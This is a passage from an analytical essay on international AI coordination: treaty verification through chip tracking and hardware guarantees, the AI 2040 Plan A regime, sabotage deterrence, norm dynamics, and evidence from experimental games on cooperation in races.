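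Some of the model's assumptions favor the agreement. Inspectors never raise a false alarm, and the level of monitoring that just deters a breakout would still let 68 percent of actual breakouts succeed. A government that insisted on keeping that figure to 10 percent would need six times as much monitoring from the start, at a cost of 5.2, to protect a gain of 1.5. On the other hand, the model treats the follower overtaking the frozen leader as decisive, although in Gan's scenario the leader would still be first to reach the final level of capability after its scheduled restart.

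Greater danger can also make the agreement harder to enforce. The payoffs above assume that a mutual race ends in catastrophe 40 percent of the time. In Gan's simulations the figure is 80 percent. At that level, a country that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. Cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

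### What inspectors could check

Counting chips is the monitoring method closest to being ready for use. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. They propose tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and developers may be able to split a training run across many sites. This method misses any chips a state smuggled or hid before the count.

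Chips could also report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers around the world. The owner would not have to admit inspectors or reveal the exact site. But anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so the method probably requires more secure chips than those now in use.

Inspectors need to know what the chips are being used for as well as where they are. Under a system of declared training runs, each data centre keeps a record of its work, and inspectors repeat part of that work to check the record. The owner then has to show that the chip-hours left unexplained are too few for a forbidden run. The main weakness is that the work has to be repeated in a place where neither side can steal the other's secrets, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that such a place will be easy to build.

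*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a way for rivals to check each other's AI computation without having to trust the same chips. Devices on the data centre's cables capture its traffic. The owner keeps the data, and the inspector receives only a hash of each piece, a short code that would no longer match if the owner altered the original. Later the inspector picks some pieces at random, and the owner has to feed the originals into an isolated system that checks the computation and reveals only what the parties agreed to disclose. The goal is a system that engineers could fit to existing data centres in weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

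A mismatch wouldn't prove cheating, because a cosmic ray can flip a bit in a computer's memory. But if the parties excuse every mismatch, cheats can pass off violations as malfunctions, and if they treat every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The draft therefore calls for an agreed procedure in which the owner discloses more and more information until investigators can attribute the mismatch to error or malice, but it doesn't specify the details.

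A cruder approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, perhaps 128 at a time, and restricting how much data can enter and leave each group. Chips that answer users mostly send text, whereas chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates. If an update contains one byte for each of a trillion parameters, sending it at 10 megabytes a second takes about 28 hours. These limits would need only small changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. They would be less effective if developers found ways to train with fewer or smaller updates.

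The most ambitious method builds the limits into the hardware. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor that monitors an AI chip and can restrict what it does. It sits inside a casing that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

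Making rivals trust the hardware would take longer. In *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), Aarne and Petrie (2025) recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Rivals could design a new device together and make each other justify every choice. Or each bloc could supply its own security processor, and the chip would lock itself if the two processors' outputs differed. Neither bloc could then use a secret flaw in its own processor without the other processor exposing it.

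Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one finished device in every thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. That is useful against a cheat who needs thousands of chips for a secret training run. But a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model, and the test would miss that device 999 times out of 1,000. Ordinary chips that already exist would need separate controls.

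Aarne and Petrie also consider letting the parties update the rules inside the chips. Updates would expire after a set time, with a baseline set of rules as a fallback. This would build the treaty's provisions for change into the hardware, but the old problem of who can block an update would remain.

Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is somewhat more hopeful. It concludes that, even on pessimistic assumptions, states could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Both reports imply that work on verification has to start before there is a treaty. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. A government that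 expects AGI in 2028 may have to make do with counting chips, visiting sites and interviewing staff.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a complete regime of this kind, called Plan A. The plan is a recommendation written as a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the countries first declare their computing power and stop new training runs, then negotiate at length before resuming them.

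Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, explains how the two governments could do this without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, then move the chips to licensed sites that the other side can audit. The planners expect to find 98.5 percent of existing chips and estimate that the monitoring equipment would take one or two years to prepare.

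Plan A uses several of the flexible terms described above. Both countries cap AI capabilities and raise the cap at the same time and by the same amount. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems reach the level of the most brilliant people, and use those systems to work on safety. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, so they have some reason to join and stay.

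The planners don't expect the agreement to last forever. Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Better algorithms might eventually make chip controls ineffective. The 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors missed could also be used for a secret military project, though the planners think it would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage.

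In Gan's account of Plan A, the pause lasts five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in the main example. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because a cheat in Gan's model can use all its chips, while a cheat under Plan A can use only those it has hidden. But research speed in Gan's model varies with the square root of computing power, so 1.5 percent of the chips would still allow about 12 percent of the original speed. Gan's follower does its own research at only 13 percent of the leader's pace, yet it can catch a halted leader in a year because it has so much to copy. The follower only has to reach the level where the leader stopped, whereas the planners' estimate is for a project that has to go far beyond it. Even so, missing 1.5 percent of the chips is not obviously safe, especially under a plan that makes research more transparent.

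Controlling chips may not be enough to keep the United States and China evenly matched. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150 percent a year with AI's help while China's grows by 100 percent. If the two economies started equal, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years. Plan A therefore confines this kind of growth to special zones that all parties monitor, which gives inspectors much more to check.

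Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the two governments would ever agree to these terms. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to make. If the United States kept a decisive lead instead, Beijing would regard the agreement as containment. Better inspection can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much power each side should have. Astral Codex Ten replies in effect that the gains from AI would be large enough to satisfy everyone. This reply is persuasive if governments mainly want wealth, but less so if they care about being ahead.

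### When inspection is itself a threat

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections may reveal more than whether a country is complying. Inspectors who see enough to rule out cheating may also learn where the country's weapons are and how to destroy them. An agreement is possible only if some level of access gives enough assurance and is still safe for the inspected country. Coe and Vaynman find that the lack of such a level undermined arms control among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

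Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but this danger can be added as a further cost per unit of monitoring. In the main example, the resources cost 27 per unit, and cooperation is impossible even at the start if the total cost exceeds 47. The agreement would therefore fail immediately if each country valued its loss of security at more than about three quarters of what it spent on monitoring.

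Inspections of AI data centres could reveal training methods, customers' data or the models themselves. A rival that stole the leader's model could catch up without doing the research. The methods that disclose only hashes, or only a chip's approximate location, are meant to provide enough access for verification without creating these risks. They may protect algorithms fairly well. Protecting the data centres from attack is harder, because under an agreement that accounts for nearly every chip, each side learns where most of the other's chips are.

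### Sabotage as a substitute for a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using this vulnerability as a deterrent. It argues that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to gain a decisive advantage through AI, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps with missile strikes on data centres. If every state expects this, none has much reason to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and suggests making it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and keeping AI facilities open to attack.

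Unlike an inspection regime, this form of deterrence doesn't require anyone's consent, so it could work even where negotiations have failed. It can also serve as the penalty for breaking a treaty.

One important weakness of the analogy with nuclear weapons is that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a state would have to decide from incomplete intelligence whether a rival's AI project was about to become decisive. It could start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts too early, but by waiting it risks letting the rival grow strong enough to defend itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the dangers of a race but accept that carefully designed deterrence might help discourage racing.

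Sabotage might also achieve less than its advocates hope. Researchers would keep their knowledge after their machines were destroyed, and copies of their models may survive elsewhere. Under Gan's assumption about research speed, a state that lost half its chips would do its own research only 29 percent more slowly, and an attacker would have to destroy three quarters of the chips to halve that speed. An attack on that scale against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous, so the rival might not believe a threat to carry it out.

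States that did believe it would have good reason to bury their data centres or spread them over many secret sites. Hendrycks and colleagues want facilities to stay exposed, but a government that feared an attack would agree only if it trusted its rivals not to attack as long as it complied. If it hid its chips, both saboteurs and treaty inspectors would have more trouble seeing what it was doing.

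## Shared norms and expectations

Treaties and inspection systems take years to build, and rivals in AI may need to cooperate before any exist. Until then they may have to rely on norms, which are rules that people follow because they expect others to follow them and to disapprove of anyone who breaks them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) adds that a norm applies to actors with a particular identity, such as doctors or civilized states. Norms are hard to observe directly, but people who break one usually feel obliged to explain themselves. For example, the United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, which it probably would not have done if nobody had thought land mines were wrong.

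People may condemn a laboratory for breaking a norm it never accepted, whereas a treaty binds only those who sign it. Norms also differ from reputations, which belong to individual actors and depend on their records. A new laboratory has no record, but it can know from its first day that responsible developers test their models for dangerous abilities before releasing them.

### What each party expects of the other

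Norms matter most when racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose A and B face these payoffs:

| Stag hunt | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains itself | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p from restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, from racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing only if p is two-thirds or more. A can't estimate p from the payoffs alone, but it can if there is a norm of restraint that similar actors have usually followed.

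Without a norm, A might reasonably think B equally likely to race or show restraint. Restraint would then have an expected payoff of 2 and racing 2.5, so A would race. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy does better against a rival who is equally likely to make either choice. Here that is mutual racing, although mutual restraint would give both parties twice the payoff. With the payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer, A needs only a one-in-three chance of B's restraint, so mutual restraint is risk-dominant and there is much less need for a norm.

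### How slight doubt leads to a race

Real rivals do not know their payoffs exactly. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, Carlsson and van Damme (1993) studied games in which each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, rational players have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium.

An example in Morris and Shin (2000), *Global Games*, shows how this happens and is easy to adapt to AI. Let d be the danger that a party brings on itself by racing, so that racing alone is worth 5 − d and a joint race is worth 4 − d to each party. In the table above, d is 2. Whatever the other party does, racing is best if d is below 1 and restraint is best if d is above 4. If d is between 1 and 4, restraint is worthwhile only if the chance that the other party holds back is at least (4 − d)/3.

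Suppose each party has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of d. A party whose estimate is below 1 will race. A party whose estimate is just above 1 would restrain itself only if it were almost certain that its rival would too. But its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher, so there is a roughly even chance that the rival's estimate is below 1 and the rival will race. The party therefore races too, which makes racing the best choice for a party with a slightly higher estimate, and so on upwards. The process stops at 2.5, where an even chance of the rival's restraint is enough to justify restraint. The same reasoning works downwards from 4, so parties race below 2.5 and restrain themselves above it.

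When d is 2, both parties therefore race, even if both know that d is very close to 2 and that mutual restraint would be better. If errors never exceed 0.1 and A sees 2, A knows that B sees at least 1.8. But B might see 1.8 and think that A sees 1.6, and after six such steps the imagined estimate is below 1. Morris and Shin mention that van Damme linked this effect to Thomas Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, in which each side may strike because it fears that the other fears an attack.

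The argument only works if there is some chance, however small, that the danger is low enough for racing to be right whatever the rival does. That is easy to grant for AI, since some developers believe the danger is that low. The argument also assumes that the parties can follow a long chain of reasoning about each other, although Morris and Shin point out that the parties would reach the same result if each simply treated the other's choice as a coin toss. Private doubt leads to restraint rather than racing when d is between 2.5 and 4, although a joint race would also be an equilibrium in that range if everybody knew d exactly.

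Restraint is harder to sustain among more rivals. With n parties, the rule of thumb is to treat every possible number of other parties restraining themselves as equally likely, so the chance that all the others hold back is 1/n. Suppose restraint pays 4 if everyone joins in and 0 otherwise, while racing pays 5 − d if all the others hold back and 4 − d if any of them race. Restraint then has the higher expected payoff only if d is above 4 − 3/n. This cutoff rises from 2.5 with two parties to 3.4 with five and 3.7 with ten.

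### Why it matters that information is public

More accurate private intelligence about the danger would not help these parties, because the result holds however small their errors are. Public information could help, because each party knows that its rival has seen it too.

Suppose each party combines a shared published estimate of d (standard error 0.6) with private evidence (standard error 0.35). Each then gives its private evidence about three times as much weight as the published estimate. By Morris and Shin's formula, a published estimate of 2 raises the cutoff from 2.5 to about 3.7, and a published estimate of 3 lowers it to about 1.3.

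A party whose combined estimate is 2.6 would therefore race in the first case and hold back in the second, because the published figure changes what it expects its rival to think. If the published figure is 2 and A still thinks d is 2.6, A's private evidence must be unusually worrying, and B has probably seen something less alarming.

If the published estimate were slightly more accurate, with a standard error below about 0.56, both outcomes would again be equilibria for some published figures. The parties would then know enough about each other's beliefs to coordinate on either outcome, and a norm could determine which one they chose.

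Rivals can rarely achieve perfect common knowledge, but they can cooperate without it. Morris and Shin describe a weaker condition, called common p-belief, in which everyone thinks a fact at least p likely to be true, thinks it at least p likely that everyone else does, and so on. When d is 2, a p of two-thirds is enough. A government that sees a joint announcement should then show restraint if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other government has seen it and will do the same.

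Advertising provides some indirect evidence that publicity has this effect. Morris and Shin report a study by Michael Chwe of the unusually high price per viewer of Super Bowl commercials. He found that the companies paying this premium tended to sell products that people want more when others buy them too, such as computers or beer, rather than products like batteries. The evidence is only suggestive, because Chwe had to judge which products belonged in which group.

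For AI, this means a published test result can do more for cooperation than the same result given in two confidential briefings. It also means a public assurance that the danger is low can start a race, even among parties who privately doubt that assurance.

A public promise is less informative than public evidence. In the table above, a party that intends to race still prefers its rival to hold back, because it would get 3 instead of 2, so it has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do. An open letter like the one from AI companies' employees in July 2026 at least shows readers how many people are willing to take a position publicly, which is hard to learn from private conversations.

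### Norms that spread by imitation

The reasoning so far assumes that players calculate carefully. Evolutionary game theory instead studies players who copy whoever is doing well. In a typical model, a player compares its payoff with that of another player chosen at random and adopts the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βx)), where x is the other's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of selection. At β = 2, a player has an 88 percent chance of copying another whose payoff is one point higher. Players also occasionally try a strategy at random.

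The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, and his collaborators have applied this method to AI in papers beginning with *To regulate or not* (2019). In their model, a team must complete a certain number of rounds of work to win a large prize. Unsafe teams move s times as fast as safe ones and save the cost of precautions, but each risks a disaster in which it loses everything. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) gives the earnings in each round. If the market is worth 4, precautions cost 1 and s is 1.5, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. When a safe team meets an unsafe one, the safe team earns 0.6 and the unsafe team earns 2.4.

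If the final prize is so large that these earnings hardly matter, the results for s = 1.5 depend on the risk of disaster:

| Chance that an unsafe team loses everything | What would be best for the teams | What spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Everyone unsafe | Unsafe development |
| 33% to 78% | Everyone safe | Unsafe development |
| Above 78% | Everyone safe | Safe development |

From 67 to 78 percent, the teams are in a stag hunt. They would all do better by being safe, yet unsafe development still spreads. Safety becomes risk-dominant at 78 percent, so imitation and slight private doubt favor the same outcome here.

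Punishing all unsafe teams could correct behavior in the middle row, but it would also slow development in the top row, where the teams do better by hurrying. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) therefore proposes letting teams decide whether to commit to safety, and penalizing only those that commit and then break their word. According to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), this greatly reduces unsafe conduct in the middle row and avoids over-regulation. Each team can make its commitment conditional on the other's. The norm works only if breaking a promise leaves a team worse off than never having made one, which requires somebody to detect the breach and be willing to impose the penalty.

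The 2026 paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* adds conditional players, who respond to what their rival did in the previous round and start either safe or unsafe. When selection is strong, players who are always unsafe do best if the maximum risk is 10 percent, conditional players who start unsafe do best at 60 percent, and conditional players who start safe do best at 90 percent. If both kinds of conditional player copy their rival's last move, two that start safe will stay safe and two that start unsafe will stay unsafe. They differ only in their first move, which they make before they know anything about each other, and a norm could guide that choice.

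The evolutionary model fits the human players' choices best when β is 0.01. At that value, a one-point lead raises the chance of being copied from 50 to only 50.25 percent, so most of the behavior in the fitted model is close to random. The model reproduces the broad pattern, but the match is weak evidence that imitation produced it.

*Trust or Check* (2026) models users who can always adopt a developer's systems, never adopt them, or decide based on what they find when they pay to monitor the developer. Users could thus enforce a norm that rivals would not enforce against each other. It is unclear how well this would work in a race, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the effect of public scandals on developers' incentives as an open question.

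All these models suit industries with many firms better than they suit frontier AI. Frontier AI has only a handful of laboratories, so each has few others to imitate, and none could learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

### How norms form and come apart

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. Activists, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some states to adopt it. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow quickly because they want to be seen as legitimate, fit in, or be well thought of. Finally, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Many norms never get that far. The campaign against alcohol, for example, did not spread the way the campaign for women's suffrage did, although many of the same people organized both.

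A norm rarely reaches its turning point before about a third of states have adopted it. Twenty states adopted women's suffrage between 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next 20 years. Support for the ban on anti-personnel land mines grew much faster, from 60 states in May 1997 to 124 in December.

A norm of slowing AI development would need both the United States and China, even if a third of the world's states had adopted it. Finnemore and Sikkink call a state critical if a norm can't achieve its purpose without that state. The land-mine ban spread and protected people in other countries even though the United States refused to join. But if either the United States or China refused to slow AI development, everyone would still be exposed to the danger, and the other country would have a strong reason to race.

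Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms tend to be more effective when they are clear and specific, or when they prohibit physical harm to innocent people and the chain from cause to injury is short. "Test a model for these five abilities before release" is therefore a more promising norm than "develop AI responsibly". Campaigners against land mines could show photographs of the wounded, but people who worry about future AI systems mostly have to describe harm that has not happened.

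Norms can also collapse quickly. For example, ten developers might all be holding back, but the most nervous will continue only if all nine others do, the next needs eight others, the next seven, and so on down to one that needs only one other. The tenth then starts racing for its own reasons. Each of the remaining nine now has only eight others holding back, so the most nervous leaves. That leaves only seven others for the next, which also leaves, and soon everyone is racing. If the developer that needed eight others had needed only seven, the collapse would have stopped after two departures, even though the two groups would have looked equally united from outside before anyone left.

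Prompt disapproval can interrupt this process by showing the remaining developers that most people still support the rule. Excuses can also help, because a laboratory that calls its breach an emergency measure concedes that the rule exists. Calling the rule obsolete invites others to abandon it.

### Experts who agree on the problem

Groups of experts can help norms form faster. The political scientist Peter Haas calls such a group an epistemic community if its members agree on what causes a problem and what should be done about it. Finnemore and Sikkink recount his study of the Mediterranean clean-up, in which ecologists persuaded governments to create new agencies and then staff them with like-minded ecologists. Officials in rival governments who had the same training could then expect each other to interpret the evidence the same way.

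Experts can also make a norm more likely to last, because professional training teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Biologists applied a norm to their own research in the moratorium before the 1975 Asilomar conference. But a profession can block a norm too. Economists at the World Bank resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

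AI researchers are only partly such a community. Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter of September 2026 in which more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. But in the surveys described earlier, experts' predictions of when AGI will arrive differed by decades. They may not need to agree on that to start forming a norm, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2050 can agree that a model that helps people make biological weapons is too dangerous to release. Agreement among American researchers alone would not help Washington much in predicting what Beijing will do, so the community would have to include people whom the Chinese government listens to.

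### Changing forecasts and decisive stakes

One argument for relying on norms is that they can keep parties restrained when calculations of self-interest don't. A party that recalculates its interests after every new forecast may switch between restraint and racing several times a year, and its rivals can't plan around it. A party that follows a norm out of habit is easier to predict. Even mild disapproval can help. In the stag hunt above, if outsiders condemn every racer and this lowers a racer's payoff by 0.5, restraint does as well as racing when the rival is equally likely to do either. If only a rival that has itself held back condemns the racer, the condemnation has to lower the payoff by 1.

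The argument against is that disapproval has limited force, and the prize for racing may be large enough to outweigh it. Suppose one party comes to believe that racing alone would win it a decisive strategic advantage worth 30 instead of 3. Racing is now its best choice whatever its rival does. Even if it were sure that its rival would hold back, disapproval would have to lower its payoff by 26 to keep it from racing. If its rival knows this, the rival will also race, although it would still prefer mutual restraint.

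The record of poison gas fits both arguments. Germany and Britain held large stocks during the Second World War and did not use them against each other on the battlefield, even when they faced defeat. But each could have retaliated in kind, so fear may explain their restraint as well as the norm does. In the 1980s Iraq used gas on a large scale against Iran, which was much less able to retaliate. The norm did not prevent this, but Finnemore and Sikkink credit the formal rules against chemical and biological weapons with helping states to coordinate sanctions on Iraq and inspections of its arsenal after the Gulf War.

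An AI norm is therefore more likely to hold when rivals revise their forecasts than when they believe the next system will decide everything. In the second case, the best protection may be the engineers and officials who would have to carry out the breach. They feel their colleagues' disapproval before anyone has won, and some might refuse or tell the public. This protection weakens as AI systems do more of the research, because a leader then needs fewer people's cooperation to break the norm.

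## Experiments: laboratory games and crisis simulations

Backward induction assumes that players reason flawlessly, while the evolutionary models assume that they imitate. Economists have tested both ideas by paying people to play the games. Most players were students, and they rarely had more than about 40 dollars or euros at stake.

### Known and unknown endings

In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó had 390 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, who earned $18.94 on average, play prisoner's dilemmas. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the same two players would play another. The chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters, so the games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, the players knew that each game would last exactly one, two or four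 rounds. No two players met in more than one game.

These are the shares of players who cooperated, leaving out the first three games, in which they were still learning:

| Game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-in-four chance of another round | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

Both games had the same expected length at the start, so the gap in round 1 comes from the known ending, not the number of rounds. By round 4 of the fixed game, players cooperated about as rarely as those who met for a single round. A known last date therefore reduces cooperation, as theory predicts, but more slowly, since a third of the players still cooperated at the start.

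Dal Bó also tested the condition under which grim trigger can sustain cooperation, using two similar sets of payoffs. In both, a betrayer got 100 points and the victim got 10. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points and mutual defection paid 35 in the first set, compared with 75 and 45 in the second. Cooperation requires at least a 54 percent chance of another round with the first set and 45 percent with the second. When the chance was 50 percent, both players cooperated in 3 percent of rounds with the first set and 19 percent with the second. The theory correctly predicted which set would produce more cooperation, but cooperation was uncommon even where it was an equilibrium.

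Other evidence on how endings affect cooperation is less clear. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) mentions an experiment in which groups contributed no more to a common fund when the ending was random than when it was fixed, although contributions fell more sharply as a fixed ending approached.

### How much practice people need

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined the data from 15 papers, with 2,415 players in all. Using one set of payoffs, they estimated how many players would cooperate in the first round of a game:

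| Game | 10.5% chance of another round | 89.5% chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| A player's first | 49% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 81% |

Beginners' choices depended little on how long the relationship was likely to last. They learned to cooperate when it was likely to continue, and to defect when it wasn't, only after several games. This weakens the argument that a long future will keep AI rivals cooperating, because they won't get fifteen attempts to learn the same lesson. Governments' long experience of repeated dealings over trade and arms might serve as practice, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

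In the seventh game, 49 percent of players cooperated where cooperation was an equilibrium and 14 percent where it was not. Rates varied widely around the 49 percent average. With an 87.5 percent chance of another round, about 86 percent cooperated in one version and only about a third in another. The temptation to betray was somewhat larger in the second version, but the main difference was that the loss from being betrayed was more than ten times as large. The equilibrium condition does not include this loss because it assumes that each player is sure what the other will do.

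Cooperation was more common where it was also risk dominant, meaning here that grim trigger does better than constant defection against a partner who is equally likely to play either. Let g be the extra gain from betraying a cooperator and ℓ the loss from being betrayed, both measured as multiples of what mutual cooperation adds to mutual defection. The condition is then

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

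This condition is much stricter when applied to the earlier examples of rivals facing a shock that ends their relationship. In those examples, each rival receives 3 a year from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection, and has a patience of 0.95.

| Payoff to betrayer and victim | Time before the rival responds | Highest yearly chance of the shock if cooperation must be an equilibrium | Highest if it must also be risk dominant |
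|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | One year | 47% | 37% |
| 20 and −15 | One year | 6% | 0.8% |
| 20 and −15 | One month | 72% | 48% |

A party that sees a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050 puts the yearly chance at about 3 percent. With high stakes and a slow response, that satisfies the equilibrium condition but not the stricter risk-dominance condition, so even rivals with long timelines might fail to cooperate. With a response time of a month, rivals who expect transformative AI by the end of 2028 would satisfy both. Satisfying both may still not be enough, since Dal Bó and Fréchette found versions of the game in which cooperation was risk dominant and most players still defected.

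Experiments support the case for fast, accurate monitoring. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) describes work by Friedman and Oprea in which cooperation rose dramatically when players could react to each other almost continuously. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Aoyagi and Fréchette in which players saw only a noisy signal of what had happened, and cooperation fell as the noise increased.

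### How cooperation unravels

Embrey and colleagues tested whether people who know which round is last eventually learn to defect from the beginning. They had 212 undergraduates at New York University play 20 or 30 games each, with either four or eight rounds per game. Mutual cooperation paid each player 51 and mutual defection 39. In an easy version, a betrayer got 63 and the victim 22; in a difficult version, the betrayer got 87 and the victim 5.

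For each version, one can calculate how confident a player must be that its partner is playing grim trigger, rather than always defecting, for grim trigger to be worth trying.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperated in round 1, games 1–15 | Cooperated in round 1, games 16–30 | Cooperated in the last round, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, four rounds | 100% | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult, eight rounds | 41% | 49% | 57% | 4% |
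| Easy, four rounds | 41% | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | 80% | 88% | 3% |

The two middle versions differ in length but require the same confidence, and players cooperated at similar rates in round 1. This counts against the common explanation that people cooperate in long games because they can't reason back through so many rounds. A long game seems to help because players can gain more from cooperating, while a player who starts out trusting can still be betrayed only once.

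With practice, most players settled on cooperating up to some chosen round and defecting after that. The best reply to a partner who will defect in round 7 is to defect in round 6, so players gradually began defecting earlier. In the easy eight-round version, among pairs that got past the first round, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved about one round earlier for every ten games. Embrey and colleagues then simulated up to 1,000 games with a model fitted to the players' behavior. In the simulations, first-round cooperation stayed high for a very long time in the easy eight-round version but soon fell below 10 percent in the other three versions.

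In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2017), Mao, Dworkin and colleagues recruited 94 people online to play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. For several days, players defected earlier and earlier in the games, but this trend stopped after about a week. Roughly 40 percent of the players never defected first, even when this lowered their payoffs considerably, and their steadiness kept cooperation going.

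AI rivals probably would not include so many people of this kind. An AI laboratory's investors may replace a chief executive who loses money on principle. Embrey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kagel and McGee in which teams of two discussed each move. The teams defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unravelled faster. They tried to guess when the other team would defect and to defect one round earlier, without considering that the other team might be planning the same thing.

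In all these games the players knew either which round was the last or the odds of another round. *The Shadow of the Past* reports an experiment in which they knew neither and could only learn from earlier games. Cooperation declined during each game and broke down towards the end, which suggests that players had begun to guess when games usually finished. It recovered whenever a new game began, and average cooperation rose from game to game. Pairs who both cooperated at the start often kept cooperating for a long time. Rivals in AI have no earlier race from which to guess when theirs will end, but the lasting effect of early cooperation suggests that their first moves will matter a great deal.

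### When everyone can lose everything

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) presents a game with a possible shared disaster, which a prisoner's dilemma lacks. Six players each get €40. In each of ten rounds, every player gives €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund, and the group has to collect €120 in total. If it succeeds, everyone keeps what they have left. If it fails, they risk losing it all, with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent depending on the group.

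A fair share is €20 each. The average amounts a player would keep show how the risk changes the game:

| Risk after a failure | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives anything | What the groups did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | About half reached the target |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | Most failed |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | Most failed |

When the chance of losing the remaining money is 10 percent, letting the group fail makes financial sense. At 90 percent, every player gains if the group succeeds, yet half of the groups failed, mostly by a narrow margin. A near miss is the worst result, since members of a group that collects €114 have €21 each and a 90 percent chance of losing it. Each can expect €2.10, about half of what they would expect if nobody had given anything.

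These percentages don't carry over directly to AI. Success costs players half their money, so it pays only if the risk is above 50 percent. If restraint required rivals to give up 5 percent of what they had, a more than 5 percent risk of losing everything would justify it. But like the players, AI rivals can fail even when they have a common interest in succeeding and know it.

Inequality makes it harder to agree on who should pay. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 percent version and compared it with one in which group members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players paid a disproportionate share. Rivals in AI are also unequal, but a laggard that thinks a pause is unfair can race instead of joining it.

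### Uncertainty about the loss and about the threshold

Suppose ten players have 40 each and must give a total of 100, or each will lose 30. If nine players give 10 each, the tenth would save 10 by giving nothing but lose 30, so it gives 10. If the players know only that the loss is between 20 and 40, the tenth still gives 10, because even the smallest possible loss is larger than 10.

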